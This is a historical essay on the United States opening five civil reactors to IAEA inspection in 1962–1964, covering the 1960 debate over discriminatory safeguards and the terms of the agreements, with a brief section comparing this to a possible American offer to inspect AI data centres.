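# American civil reactors under voluntary IAEA inspection in the 1960s, and what a similar offer on AI computing would involve

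## Nuclear inspection in 1960 and the American offer

Between 1962 and 1964 the United States opened five of its civil reactors to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA, founded in Vienna in 1957, promotes civil nuclear energy and checks that countries do not turn it to military use. No treaty obliged the United States to let the inspectors in. Everybody knew that the country was making nuclear weapons in other plants, so the visits could not serve as a test of whether it was. At the time, the American government was asking other countries to accept the same inspections, and several of them called the system discriminatory.

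### Reactors and plutonium

About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Most power reactors run on natural or slightly enriched uranium, neither of which is suitable for a bomb. But while the reactor runs, some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium, which a country could extract from the spent fuel and possibly use in a weapon, as the IAEA (1960) explained in its *Bulletin*. Some research reactors pose a more direct problem because they run on uranium enriched to 90 per cent, which is already bomb material. Plutonium, enriched uranium and uranium-233 (which reactors can make from thorium) are together called special fissionable material.

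The amount of plutonium a reactor can make depends largely on its heat output, measured in thermal megawatts. The IAEA's first inspection rules, *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), put a graphite reactor of 100 thermal megawatts in the class of plants that use or make 25 to 30 kilograms a year of plutonium or its equivalent. If all of that is plutonium, the reactor makes roughly three-quarters of a gram a day for each megawatt of heat. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki held about six kilograms of plutonium. Yankee, the large power plant at Rowe, Massachusetts, could make more than 100 kilograms a year. *Safeguarding Atoms for Peace* (Willrich, 1966) took that figure from congressional testimony by Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal body that ran the American military and civil nuclear programme.

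Safeguards are the records, reports and inspections meant to detect military use of civil nuclear material or plants. Under the 1961 rules, the IAEA first examined a plant's design. The inspected country then kept accounts of the plant's nuclear material and sent the agency reports, normally twice a year. If more material went missing than the plant's ordinary losses could explain, the country had 48 hours to notify the IAEA. Inspectors audited the accounts and measured and sampled the material.

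IAEA inspectors could not stop anyone from taking nuclear material. In 1961 the State Department appointed a panel of advisers under the physicist Henry Smyth, who also represented the United States at the IAEA. Congress printed their report in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *United States Policy Toward the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1962). The advisers described the technical aim of inspection as detecting a diversion within a reasonable time after it happened. The IAEA's Board of Governors could then cut off assistance, call for the return of what the agency had supplied and report the country to the United Nations Security Council.

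### From American inspectors to international ones

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and governments took four years to set one up. In the meantime the United States signed agreements with individual countries, offering nuclear assistance in exchange for a promise to use it peacefully. American inspectors checked that the recipients kept the promise, an arrangement officials called bilateral safeguards. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, a progress report to the National Security Council, gives the size of the system in October 1960 as 62 facilities in 23 countries. American inspectors were tracking over 20 tonnes of uranium fuel and 365 tons of the heavy water that some reactors need to slow their neutrons. Inspections were running on schedule and without incident.

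American officials wanted to hand over inspection because they worried about competition among sellers, not because their own inspections had failed. By 1962 the world could produce more uranium than military and commercial users were likely to need, and some producers felt that safeguards got in the way of sales, though Smyth's advisers thought they were wrong. Buyers who disliked inspection could look for a seller who didn't require it, and if enough sellers dropped the requirement, the system might break down within a few years. The 1960 progress report already mentions rumours that the Soviet Union would offer India a large power reactor on easy credit and without safeguards. If all suppliers agreed to use a single inspectorate, inspection would no longer be part of the bargaining.

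National pride also affected how countries chose between the IAEA and bilateral help. Smyth's advisers thought that many countries would rather deal with an international agency than with one of the nuclear powers, because bilateral help could carry "the flavor of paternalism and the hint of dependence". Sterling Cole, a former congressman and the IAEA's first Director General, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that foreign officials had told him they personally preferred going to the United States, which was quick and generous, but that being beholden to one government was bad politics at home. Chet Holifield, who chaired the hearing, had heard that most countries hesitated to use the IAEA at all. Cole admitted that he was reporting conversations. The agreements that countries later signed are better evidence than either man's impression.

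The financial argument was weaker because it depended on the IAEA paying for its own inspections. If it did, every handover would save the United States the cost of inspectors. David Toll, the committee's staff counsel, believed that most of those concerned wanted the IAEA to pay, but Cole could not remember anyone settling the matter before he left Vienna.

The handover could also bring inspectors into plants where the government did not want them. Representative Craig Hosmer pointed out that the United States might take back spent fuel from abroad and process it in plants that it had not separated from its military ones. He asked how it would keep IAEA inspectors from following the fuel inside. Smyth conceded that the difficulty was real but hoped it would pass once other countries, or American companies, built processing plants for purely peaceful work.

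The handover was made through a transfer agreement, a three-party contract that passes the inspection duties in a bilateral agreement to the IAEA. The United States, Japan and the IAEA signed one in September 1963. American officials had been encouraging their partners to move towards the IAEA for some time. They let the bilateral agreements with Chile, Colombia, Lebanon and Pakistan expire, and renewed six others for only two years, hoping that these countries would turn to the IAEA for future help. They still expected to keep bilateral agreements where the United States had large joint programmes or political reasons to prefer them.

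### The first IAEA rules and their size limit

The IAEA needed rules before it could take over anything. Its members argued about them for nearly three years before the Board approved a first set, INFCIRC/26, on 31 January 1961. The rules did not bind any country by themselves. They applied to reactors and material that the IAEA supplied, to bilateral arrangements if the parties asked, and to a country's own nuclear activities if that country asked. They covered only reactors of less than 100 thermal megawatts, the nuclear material in those reactors, and small research facilities. The Board put off writing procedures for other kinds of plant until they were needed, and it exempted mines.

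Within that range, inspectors were to visit often enough that the error in measuring a reactor's material between visits stayed within 0.2 kilograms of plutonium or its equivalent. The IAEA allowed at most one routine inspection a year at a reactor that used or made between one and five kilograms annually, and one more for each further five kilograms, up to six. At most about five kilograms would therefore pass through between visits, so keeping the error to 0.2 kilograms meant measuring to within 4 per cent. But the rules define that error as one standard deviation, so if the errors are normally distributed, about one measurement in three will be off by more than that. This looks tolerable for a single small reactor, since 200 grams is far less than a bomb requires, but the shortfalls could add up with many reactors or much larger ones.

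The size limit was the more serious gap, because the biggest power plants would make the most plutonium. In the United States, the Dresden plant near Chicago was already running in October 1960, and Yankee had started its chain reaction. Each was designed to deliver more than 100 megawatts of electricity, and a plant's heat output is about three times its electrical output, so both were far too large for the rules. The rules also left out the chemical plants that separate pure plutonium from spent fuel. At the IAEA's General Conference that September, the French delegate, Couture, observed that such plants are the easiest place to supervise a civil nuclear industry. American officials knew about these gaps, and the progress report that Lay forwarded calls the system only a first step.

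On 26 February 1964 the Board extended the rules to reactors of 100 thermal megawatts and more, in an addendum also called *The Agency's Safeguards* (1964). The addendum kept the existing scale for the number of inspections and continued it to larger quantities. Where the scale called for more than twelve inspections a year, inspectors had access to the plant at all times. That threshold was about 60 kilograms a year, well below what Yankee could make.

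### The offer and the five reactors

John McCone, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, made the first offer at the General Conference in Vienna on 21 September 1960. The IAEA's *Official Record of the Thirty-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1960) records his promise that, if the proposed rules were accepted, the United States would ask the IAEA to inspect two research and two power reactors for an agreed period. The conference backed the rules by 43 votes to 19, over the objections of India and the Soviet bloc. The United States and the IAEA signed an agreement on the four reactors on 30 March 1962, and it took effect on 1 June. In 1964, after the limit on reactor size was removed, the United States also offered Yankee. They signed a new agreement on 15 June, and it took effect on 1 August. In December 1967 President Johnson promised to open all American nuclear plants to inspection except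 those with direct significance for national security.

*International Inspections in the U.S.* (Downing, 1968), an abstract by an Atomic Energy Commission official, gives July 1961 as the date the United States proposed the four reactors. The first offer must have come earlier, because the conference record, the progress report of October 1960 and the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Report of US Delegation* (1961), dated 5 January, all describe it. Downing may have meant a formal request made after the rules took effect.

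According to the progress report, the offer was meant to provide a "field laboratory" in which the IAEA could try out its procedures, and to demonstrate that international inspection did not unduly infringe national sovereignty. The delegation's report adds that McCone presented the offer as evidence of strong American support for safeguards. These aims all concern getting the rules accepted, and none addresses unequal treatment, which India and the Soviet bloc complained about at the same conference.

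The agreements identify the reactors. The details below come from two IAEA documents titled *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Agency Safeguards*, one published for the agency's members in 1962 and the other dated 1964.

| Reactor | Place | Owner | Operator | Purpose | Thermal megawatts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven Graphite Research Reactor | Upton, New York | Atomic Energy Commission | Associated Universities, Inc. | Research | 20 | 1962 and 1964 |
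| Brookhaven Medical Research Reactor | Upton, New York | Atomic Energy Commission | Associated Universities, Inc. | Medical research | 3 | 1962 and 1964 |
| Experimental Boiling Water Reactor | Lemont, Illinois | Atomic Energy Commission | Argonne National Laboratory | Experimental power | 40 | 1962 only |
| Piqua Organic Moderated Reactor | Piqua, Ohio | Atomic Energy Commission | City of Piqua | Small power plant | 45.5 | 1962 and 1964 |
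| Yankee Nuclear Power Station | Rowe, Massachusetts | Yankee Atomic Electric Company | Yankee Atomic Electric Company | Commercial power | 600 | 1964 only |

The first four reactors all belonged to the federal government, and Piqua was still under construction when McCone offered it. The smallest was at the bottom of the range that IAEA rules generally covered, since they exempted most reactors below 3 thermal megawatts. Together the four produced 108.5 megawatts of heat.

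Yankee alone produced more than five times as much, and it was privately owned. According to the owner's website, Yankee Rowe, the company was formed in 1954 by eleven New England utilities to build a prototype nuclear power plant, which began commercial operation in 1961. The owner's figure of 185 megawatts is electrical output. Willrich regards the 1964 agreement as a full safeguards agreement and the 1962 one as closer to a training exercise.

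### From reactors to AI data centres

AI compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them. Researchers who study AI governance have proposed inspecting it for reasons similar to those in the nuclear case. Training a leading model takes a very large number of chips, only a few companies can design and make them, and the data centres draw so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Software is harder to inspect because it can be copied in seconds and leaves little to count. If inspectors could count the chips and establish roughly what work they had done, they might be able to tell whether a company or country was keeping to an agreed limit. The comparison with nuclear inspection is imperfect, because a data centre makes nothing like plutonium that can be weighed, and the same chips can serve a hospital or an army. But the United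 States is again both a supplier that sets conditions on exports and a country with much to inspect. Its companies design most of the leading chips, and it owns a large share of the world's data centres. Did opening a few American reactors answer the charge that the inspection system discriminated? And what would a comparable American offer on domestic AI data centres have to contain?

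## The charge of discrimination in the debate of 1960

In the spring of 1960, the IAEA's 23-country Board of Governors provisionally approved the rules that delegates debated in Vienna that September. The vote was sixteen to none. The Soviet bloc members, India and Ceylon abstained, and Indonesia and the United Arab Republic (then a union of Egypt and Syria) took no part. According to the U.S. State Department's *Background on IAEA Safeguards Document* (1960), the statute did not oblige the Board to consult the General Conference, where every member country has a vote. The Board consulted it anyway, which gave the opponents a second hearing before a larger audience. The IAEA's clerks summarised most of the speeches in the third person, so the surviving wording is partly theirs.

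### McCone's offer

McCone spoke on the afternoon of 21 September. He began by reading out President Eisenhower's *Message to the Fourth General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Eisenhower, 1960), which praised the agency's training and technical help and did not mention inspection. McCone then discussed research contracts, the library, fellowships and radioactive waste, and reached safeguards only near the end. The offer of four reactors is one sentence long in the IAEA record. Immediately after it, he urged support for the draft rules and recommended that countries hand over more of their bilateral safeguards.

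He gave no reason for the offer. According to the summary of his speech, he mentioned neither the field laboratory nor the demonstration about sovereignty that officials later described to the National Security Council. He also did not claim that opening four reactors would put the United States on an equal footing with the countries it wanted inspected. The Dutch delegate, Baron van Lynden, came closer to using the offer as an argument. According to the IAEA's *Official Record of the Thirty-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1960), he welcomed it in view of suggestions that a general system would be worthless, and hoped that other countries would follow the American example.

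The concern with sovereignty was a response to real objections. In the IAEA's *Official Record of the Forty-Second Plenary Meeting* (1961), the delegate of the United Arab Republic calls the proposed machinery complicated and bound to encroach on the rights of states. Brazil's delegate thought that any country that had ratified the statute had already accepted inspection in principle. Foreign inspectors in an American reactor would support Brazil's argument, since a great power would hardly accept inspection that diminished its sovereignty. But part of the fear came from the weakness of newly independent states. In April 1960 the Indian government had sent a note to the U.S. State Department (1960) explaining that countries recently freed from colonial rule worried they might lose their independence if outsiders controlled a sector as vital as power production. The United States did not face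 that risk when it let inspectors into a medical reactor on Long Island.

### Bhabha's argument

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic energy programme, spoke the next afternoon. He told the delegates that India did not oppose safeguards in principle, but that any system had to meet certain basic conditions and this one met none of them. The IAEA's *Official Record of the Fortieth Plenary Meeting* (1960) gives his argument in some detail.

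He started from the claim that safeguards would not apply to the countries most advanced in atomic energy, which were also the main producers of nuclear weapons. A country that made its own reactors and fuel did not need the help that came with inspection. His claim was accurate about the draft, and McCone and the Canadian and British delegates did not deny it when they replied to critics during the debate.

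Bhabha's next premise was that the burden of inspection must not fall on less-developed countries, because they were in no position to create a nuclear threat. If it did, he argued, it would widen the gap between rich and poor countries and so add to world tension. This is the weakest part of his argument. In the same speech he said that India knew how to build reactors to make plutonium for military purposes, though it had no intention of doing so. He meant to show that he was not pleading for India, which could manage without outside help, but he had also named a less-developed country that was not far from being able to make bomb material. Even for countries much further from that ability, inspection was a precaution in case a civil programme might later be turned to making weapons.

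Bhabha then addressed the reason supporters now gave for the system, that it would show the world inspection could work. He doubted that this would serve any useful purpose. If the system covered only programmes that were a long way from making weapons, he argued, its success would create a false sense of security. He did not mention the four American reactors in this speech, or in his other plenary speech on 30 September, but the objection also applies to them. Inspectors at Brookhaven could learn how to measure fuel and audit accounts, but not whether a nuclear power would admit them to the plants where it made weapons.

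He therefore concluded that safeguards were part of the problem of nuclear disarmament, and that nuclear powers unwilling to accept effective safeguards could not expect other countries to accept them. He said the task was "how to cage the tiger of nuclear armament which now roamed the world", not how to cage a puppy in case it grew up to bite someone.

Someone could agree that the tiger was far more dangerous than the puppies and still want to stop unarmed countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether inspecting the unarmed countries would make it easier or harder to disarm the armed ones. Bhabha expected such inspections to lead to complacency. Michaels, for Britain, called the rules a step on the road to controlled disarmament and thought that anyone who wanted disarmament ought to vote for them. Neither had any evidence, since nobody had tried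 either course.

In its April note, India had told Washington that fears of lost independence would fade only if the great powers submitted to the same system as the lesser nations, whether or not they received aid from the IAEA. The American offer partly met this condition. The United States was volunteering and asked for no aid, but McCone offered only a sample of its reactors, and India had wanted the great powers to accept the whole system. Neither the report to the National Security Council nor the American delegation's own report connects the offer with the Indian note.

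### The Soviet bloc's reply and the Western rebuttals

On 22 September Zhmudsky, the delegate of Ukraine, which had its own seat although it was part of the Soviet Union, complained that McCone had not mentioned the "scores of other reactors" in the United States that would stay outside the system, some of which had nothing to do with peaceful uses. States just beginning nuclear work, he said, would come under control at once. Zhmudsky wrongly described the four reactors on offer as three research reactors and one power reactor, when McCone had offered two of each, but this did not affect his larger point. The Australian delegate had said that morning that about 160 reactors were operating worldwide, so "scores" was a plausible figure for the United States. The following day the Byelorussian delegate dismissed the offer as "mere window-dressing", in the words of the IAEA's *Official Record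 of the Forty-First Plenary Meeting* (1960).

Emelyanov, who led the attack for the Soviet Union, cared more about who would inspect whom than about the number of reactors. He described a world divided into inspecting countries, which had nuclear weapons, and inspected countries, most of them less developed. In his account, the nuclear-armed countries proposed to keep accumulating bombs, while all other countries would promise not to make any and would open all their scientific and experimental plants to inspection.

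Emelyanov exaggerated some of his claims. On 30 September he told the conference that inspectors would have to visit a new research reactor in neutral Austria every two months to see whether its uranium was still there. In a worked example in the IAEA's *Bulletin*, a research reactor of two thermal megawatts, running on uranium enriched to 90 per cent, would have at most one routine inspection a year. The rules allowed no more than one visit every two months even at the largest reactors they covered. Unless the Austrian reactor was much larger than the one in the example, Emelyanov overstated the number of inspections about sixfold.

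It was also odd for the Soviet Union to argue for equal treatment, because it was making nuclear weapons itself and Emelyanov did not offer any Soviet reactors for inspection in return. He held that a country's signature on the IAEA statute was a sufficient guarantee, and he used the debate to promote Soviet terms of supply. Under fourteen bilateral agreements, he said, the Soviet Union had delivered 1,800 kilograms of enriched-uranium fuel elements and helped seven countries to start up reactors, all without inspectors. He compared this with 309 kilograms of uranium-235 from the United States. McCone replied that the American figure was out of date and should be 764.3 kilograms. The Soviet and American figures were not comparable, because the Soviet one was the weight of whole fuel elements, which contain much besides uranium-235.

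The Western rebuttals were strongest in arguing that recipient countries had consented to their agreements. McCone counted about 44 American bilateral agreements with about 42 countries and said that all the partners were happy with them. Delegates from the Philippines and the Netherlands denied that the terms of theirs were onerous. Abdus Salam, speaking for Pakistan, said that its agreements with the United States and Canada were voluntary and that the Americans would pay up to half the cost of a research reactor. On the last day Wershof, for Canada, was harsher. He said he had now heard Emelyanov's speech at least ten times, and that the Soviet Union had signed a statute that provided for safeguards but made only arguments for not having signed it. He accepted that Bhabha was sincere, but assured him that "in practice nothing is going to happen that will do the slightest harm". The IAEA's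 *Official Record of the Forty-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1960) prints Wershof's speech verbatim, at his request.

These replies establish that countries had agreed to inspection and that it would probably be light, but not that it was equal. A buyer can freely accept terms that the seller would never accept for itself. McCone did not return to the four reactors when he spoke again, so Zhmudsky's complaint about the others went unanswered. He did remind the delegates that Eisenhower had just proposed to the United Nations that all countries stop producing nuclear material for weapons, with verification. Adopting that proposal would have done something about Bhabha's tiger. But McCone regarded disarmament as a matter for New York and Geneva, and the delegates in Vienna were voting only on the inspection rules.

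### Four complaints under one name

Speakers used "discrimination" and "one-sided" for several different grievances, and inspecting a few American reactors bears on them very unequally.

Petrzelka, the Czechoslovak delegate, predicted on 30 September that inspectors would inspect less-advanced countries more extensively than advanced ones and interfere more in their affairs, because the draft left so much to the Director General's discretion. His complaint was about unequal procedure, with inspected countries facing different rules at the same kind of plant. Inspections of four American reactors could, in principle, show that he was wrong if inspectors asked for the same records at Brookhaven as at a research reactor in Bangkok and visited each reactor as often as its size required.

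Zhmudsky's complaint about scores of uninspected reactors concerned unequal coverage, where some countries have every plant inspected and others only a few. Offering four reactors could not remove this inequality, and it made the gap easier to describe because critics could cite the number. A bigger offer would have narrowed the gap, and opening every civil reactor in the United States would have closed it for civil plants. But Zhmudsky had also complained about reactors with no peaceful purpose, which an offer of civil reactors would not have covered.

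The complaint of unequal choice, that some countries may pick what is inspected and withdraw it while others may not, is harder to find in the speeches of 1960. The Romanian delegate came close to it when he objected that the rules bound states that needed help and left the suppliers to do as they pleased. The American offer illustrated this inequality well, since the United States had picked the reactors, attached a condition and proposed a limited period. As Salam and van Lynden insisted, countries that took foreign help also had a choice, but only between accepting inspection and going without the help.

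Emelyanov and Bhabha pressed the remaining complaint hardest: inspection closes a route to nuclear weapons for a country without them, but it closed none for the United States, which already had them. Tunisia's delegate, who belonged to neither bloc, also said that the donor states, not the recipients, could use uranium for military purposes. Inspecting civil reactors, however many, could not remove this inequality. The armed countries would have had to admit inspectors to their weapons plants or stop making weapons material.

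A fifth complaint, commercial disadvantage, became important only later in the decade. In 1960 the offer was strongest on procedure, which India contested least. On the last day Bhabha called the proposed system "non-discriminatory in form", but objected that it would be very discriminatory in practice because it would reach some countries and not others.

### Two resolutions and a vote

India drafted an alternative, which Afghanistan, Burma, Ceylon and Indonesia co-sponsored. The delegation's report, which the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission sent to the State Department in January 1961, summarises the text. A country receiving nuclear material through the IAEA would promise to use it, and anything produced from it, only for peaceful purposes. If it received more than a certain quantity of special fissionable material, it would also submit accounts. The IAEA would negotiate a schedule of inspections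 only for material of weapon strength. In deciding each case, it would consider whether the country had the industry and technical skill to divert the material. Bhabha wanted no safeguards on equipment, since a country with enough industry could copy what it had bought.

India's speeches called for a system that applied equally to all, but this text would not have sent any inspectors to the nuclear powers. It would have reduced the inequality by requiring less of the countries receiving help. It would also have introduced a new inequality, because two countries with the same material could face different inspections if one had more industry than the other. Basing inspections on the risk of diversion is defensible, since that risk does differ between countries, but it is a different principle from equal treatment, and Bhabha relied on both. India seems to have regarded the text as a stopgap,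 since in its April note it had asked for a modified system of this sort until a universal one could be worked out.

The United States and fourteen other countries sponsored the main resolution, which proposed that the conference take note of the draft rules, ask the Board to consider delegates' views before putting the rules into effect, and provide for a review after two years. Austria, Sweden and Switzerland proposed adding a clause telling the Board to respect "the principle of non-discrimination" between member states when it applied the procedures. Delegates approved the addition by 46 votes to 8, with 8 abstentions, according to the committee report, the IAEA's *Agency Safeguards* (1960). The clause protects countries that have agreements with the IAEA only against unequal application of the procedures, and does not address which countries need an agreement.

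In the same committee, where every delegation could vote, the main resolution passed by 44 to 14 with 5 abstentions. India then asked for a vote on its own text. The Americans moved not to hold one, arguing that the two approaches were incompatible, and won by 35 to 21, again with 5 abstentions. Only 19 delegations had opposed the main resolution or abstained on it, so at least two others supported a vote on India's text.

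The full conference voted 43 to 19, with 2 abstentions, on 30 September. Just before the vote, Michaels argued that the committee vote disproved the charge that the West was imposing its views. He said that only five or six of the fourteen opponents were less-developed countries, and that the five that abstained would surely have voted no if the critics had convinced them. Four of those five, Indonesia, Iraq, Morocco and Yugoslavia, then voted no. The Iraqi delegate said his country had changed its vote because the conference had never voted on India's text. The Yugoslav delegate said his country would have supported that text. Ghana also joined the opposition, as did Cuba, which had recovered its voting rights that morning despite unpaid dues. Ethiopia moved from opposing to abstaining.

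Emelyanov claimed that the minority represented most of mankind, but that could be true only if he counted the People's Republic of China, which had no seat. Michaels was right that most of the less-developed countries that voted had supported the rules. But only eight of the nineteen governments that voted against them belonged to the Soviet bloc. The other eleven included India, Indonesia, the Egyptian-led United Arab Republic, Yugoslavia and Ghana, which the United States could not dismiss as Moscow's followers.

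### Motive and persuasion

Speeches at a conference like this are good evidence of what governments wanted others to hear but poor evidence of why they acted. Private papers help with the second question, and India's are the most reassuring. Bhabha said in public in September much what his government had told Washington in April, so India had not invented the objection for the audience, though it may still have been self-interested. No comparable papers are available for the Soviet Union. Emelyanov's listeners could see that his country would gain customers if buyers came to resent inspection, and they had to judge his concern for small countries with that in mind.

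Western governments arranged much of their side of the debate in advance. The U.S. State Department's *IAEA Safeguards Document to be Considered at IAEA Fourth General Conference* (1960), an instruction sent to embassies in July, sets out a plan agreed with Britain and Canada. The three would limit discussion to the document as a whole, head off amendments, and recruit as many sponsors as possible, including some from underdeveloped countries. During the debate eight countries (Brazil, Denmark, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Portugal, Thailand and Vietnam) announced that they favoured talks on transferring their American safeguards to the IAEA. According to the progress report that Lay forwarded, they spoke "at our request", so their announcements, though possibly sincere, are not evidence that McCone's offer had impressed anybody.

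Western officials did not intend to change much in response to the critics either. They met in London in December to prepare for the Board's final vote, and minutes kept by Britain's Office of the Minister for Science (1960) record that they expected to make few amendments, and possibly none, in response to the views expressed at the conference. The British suggested dropping thorium from the rules for the time being, which they thought might not impress the opposition but could have a broader public relations value. This was a different concession from the American offer to open reactors to inspection, so it doesn't prove anything about McCone's motives. But it shows that at least one of his allies could value a gesture for its effect on onlookers even if the critics were unmoved.

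It is easier to test whether the offer persuaded anyone, because 23 governments had taken positions on the rules as Board members five months before McCone made the offer. All sixteen that had voted for the rules in April voted for the resolution in September, and all seven that had abstained or stayed out voted against it. The offer therefore won over none of the governments whose earlier position is known. Of the 41 other delegations in the final vote, 27 voted in favour, 12 voted against and 2 abstained. Some of the 27 may have found it easier to accept inspection once the Americans had volunteered for it, but none of the delegates who explained their votes on 30 September mentioned the four reactors.

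## What the agreements of 1962 and 1964 required

Bhabha had told the 1960 conference that the inspection system was non-discriminatory on paper but would discriminate in practice. Each country could ask for changes to the general rules while it negotiated its agreement, so the written terms might differ too. Anyone can compare them, because the IAEA published its agreements with the United States and with countries that received American help. If the United States obtained easier terms than a country such as Japan, the system was discriminatory even on paper, contrary to what Bhabha had said.

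### The promise and the research exemption

In the agreement on the first four reactors, which the IAEA published in 1962, the United States promised not to use the reactors, or the plutonium and other special fissionable material they produced, "in such a way as to further any military purpose". Inspectors could also check the fuel inside the reactors, but the promise did not mention fuel. The 1964 agreement extended the promise to fuel while it was in a reactor and to anything mixed with inspected material.

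Neither agreement defined a military purpose, but the phrase covers more than weapons and would presumably include designing a submarine engine. Both agreements exempted certain research, "regardless of what organization sponsors or conducts such use". The Navy could pay for an experiment at Brookhaven without breaking the promise if the work was basic research, or if it had a peaceful application and the results were open to publication. Without such a clause, a national laboratory with several government sponsors might have found the promise hard to keep.

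The exemption became slightly wider in 1964. The layout of the 1962 text attaches the publication condition to both basic research and applied work. The 1964 text attaches it only to applied work, so basic research for a military sponsor qualified even if it was never published. To verify that research was peaceful, inspectors could enter the reactor, talk to the people doing the work and read the documents kept there. They had no right to see documents kept elsewhere, such as a file in Washington giving the sponsor's reasons for paying.

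### Inspection at the reactor

The IAEA approved the designs of the first four reactors in the agreement itself. It could object to a later change only if the change would rule out peaceful use or prevent effective inspection, not on engineering grounds.

An annex defined where inspectors could go. At Brookhaven's graphite reactor, they had access to six buildings and structures, including the fan house and the chimney, but not to the laboratory next door. At the medical reactor, they had access only to the reactor's own block, not to the rest of the medical centre. At Piqua, Ohio, iron spikes marked the boundary of the 3.341-acre site. The United States could store other nuclear material inside the reactor buildings without inspection, as long as it labelled the material and kept it separate.

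The United States had to send the IAEA twelve reports a year on the graphite reactor, four on the Experimental Boiling Water Reactor, and two each on Piqua and the medical reactor. Each year, the IAEA could make up to four routine inspections of the Experimental Boiling Water Reactor and up to two each of Piqua and the medical reactor. Inspectors could visit the graphite reactor at any time, a stricter arrangement than the scale in the IAEA's 1961 rules, which stopped at six inspections a year. The likely reason is that the reactor's fuel, enriched to 90 per cent, put it above the top of the scale.

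Yankee was further above the threshold, so the IAEA's 1964 addendum gave inspectors access there at all times too. The 1964 agreement let the IAEA station inspectors in the United States and send them to such a plant without notice.

Elsewhere the inspected country had considerable control over a visit. The IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961) gave it at least a week's notice of who was coming, when, and what they would inspect, or as little as 24 hours if something had gone wrong. The country had 30 days to accept or reject each proposed inspector, and could object to one later. If it kept refusing, the Director General could take the matter to the Board. The country could send its own officials with the inspectors, provided they caused no delay, and could choose the inspectors' routes. If it disagreed with their findings, it could send the Board its own report.

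The 1962 agreement barred the IAEA from giving anyone outside its staff any information from the inspections unless the United States consented. The 1964 agreement let the agency publish summaries of what it was inspecting and pass details to its Board where the Board needed them. These limits protected commercial information, but if the offer was meant to convince doubtful governments that inspectors treated an American reactor like any other, those governments needed to see what the inspectors had done. The United States could have agreed to publish that information, but neither agreement required it to.

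Both agreements settled the question about money that Cole had been unable to answer in Congress. The IAEA paid for its inspectors' expenses and for any equipment, lodging or transport that the Americans provided. In 1962 it also promised to compensate the United States for any injury or damage the inspectors caused, but the 1964 agreement does not include that promise.

### Disputes, breaches and withdrawal

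Plutonium in spent fuel is hard to weigh until a chemical plant has separated it, so in the meantime the operator calculates the amount. The 1964 agreement, unlike that of 1962, provided that if the IAEA's calculation differed from the American one, the IAEA's figure would stand until the two sides settled the matter. If the Americans reported 98 kilograms and the IAEA calculated 102, the United States would have to account for 102. It could not reduce the amount under inspection by prolonging the argument.

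Either side could take a dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision was binding. Each side chose one, and those two chose the third. If a side failed to name its arbitrator within 30 days, the other could ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. The Board could order its decisions to take effect at once, even before the arbitrators had ruled.

The 1964 agreement also added a procedure for breaches. If the Board found that the United States had broken the agreement, it would call on the government to put things right and make whatever reports were appropriate. If that failed, the Board could suspend the IAEA's responsibility for inspecting the reactors, so that the IAEA no longer vouched for them. It could also take the measures in the IAEA's statute. Two of those measures, cutting off assistance and demanding the return of what the IAEA had supplied, would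 have had no effect because, as the opening lines of both agreements record, the United States had built the reactors without any help from the IAEA. The Board could still have reported the breach to the Security Council, but the United States had a veto there. The main penalty would therefore have been embarrassment, which would have carried some weight because the United States was urging other countries to accept inspection.

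The 1962 agreement ran for two years at three of the four reactors and one year at the fourth, the Experimental Boiling Water Reactor, and neither side had a right to leave early. The 1964 agreement ran for five years, but either side could end it on six months' notice. The 1964 agreement therefore bound the United States for less time despite its longer term, because the country could have left within six months of joining.

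The American promise ended with each agreement, and the plutonium that the reactors had made under inspection did not stay under inspection. The 1964 agreement covered only what the reactors produced during its own term, plus earlier material that was still in a reactor or mixed with inspected material. It did not cover other material that Piqua or Brookhaven had made earlier and already removed. Unless the two sides extended the first agreement, there was also a two-month gap between the agreements in the summer of 1964.

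### Substitution

The government did not want inspectors in the American chemical plants that separated plutonium from spent fuel, since these plants might also handle military material. The agreements therefore allowed the United States to remove inspected material from safeguards by substituting an equal amount of other material.

Suppose that Yankee's spent fuel contains 100 kilograms of plutonium and the government wants to send it to an uninspected plant. In the simplest case, the exchange under the 1964 agreement goes as follows:

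1. The United States reports the 100 kilograms, which have been under safeguards since the reactor made them.
2. It places under safeguards 100 kilograms of other plutonium that no one was inspecting. If the two sides expect the chemical plant to lose 1 per cent, 99 kilograms will do.
3. The IAEA suspends safeguards on the Yankee plutonium, and the fuel leaves for the uninspected plant.
4. Inspectors may now visit the substitute. They may not follow the fuel.
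5. If the Yankee plutonium comes back under safeguards, the United States may withdraw the substitute.

The IAEA had to approve the arrangement, but in the same clause it promised to approve any suspension within the United States that required its approval, so it had little power to refuse. The United States could also send out up to one kilogram of plutonium without replacing it.

The 1964 agreement relaxed the 1962 rule on the timing of substitutions but tightened it on the material. The 1962 agreement required the United States to place the substitute under safeguards before the original left, while the 1964 agreement let the two sides agree on a time, which could be later. The 1962 agreement required only an equal amount of nuclear material, a term that includes natural uranium, so read literally it would have let the United States replace a kilogram of plutonium with a kilogram of natural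 uranium. Probably nobody intended this, and the 1964 agreement ruled it out by requiring the same type of material.

The exchange left the amount of uninspected American plutonium unchanged. If the United States had 10,000 kilograms of it, placed 100 under inspection and withdrew 100 in return, it would still have 10,000. Inspectors could confirm that an amount equal to Yankee's output was not in weapons while the agreement lasted. The United States did give something up, since 100 kilograms is enough for sixteen bombs like the one that destroyed Nagasaki, at about six kilograms each. But the agreement did not limit how many bombs it could build, because it could make as much plutonium as it liked in its uninspected military reactors.

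The inspectors also could not tell what happened to the plutonium from Yankee. The United States could release it only for processing or testing, which on a strict reading ruled out making weapons. But the agreement set no date for its return and covered what would happen "when and if" it came back. The American promise applied to plutonium from the reactors "or materials substituted therefor", which suggests that the promise moved to the substitute along with the inspections. A lawyer could argue that it still applied to the original as well, but inspectors could not have checked whether the United States was complying.

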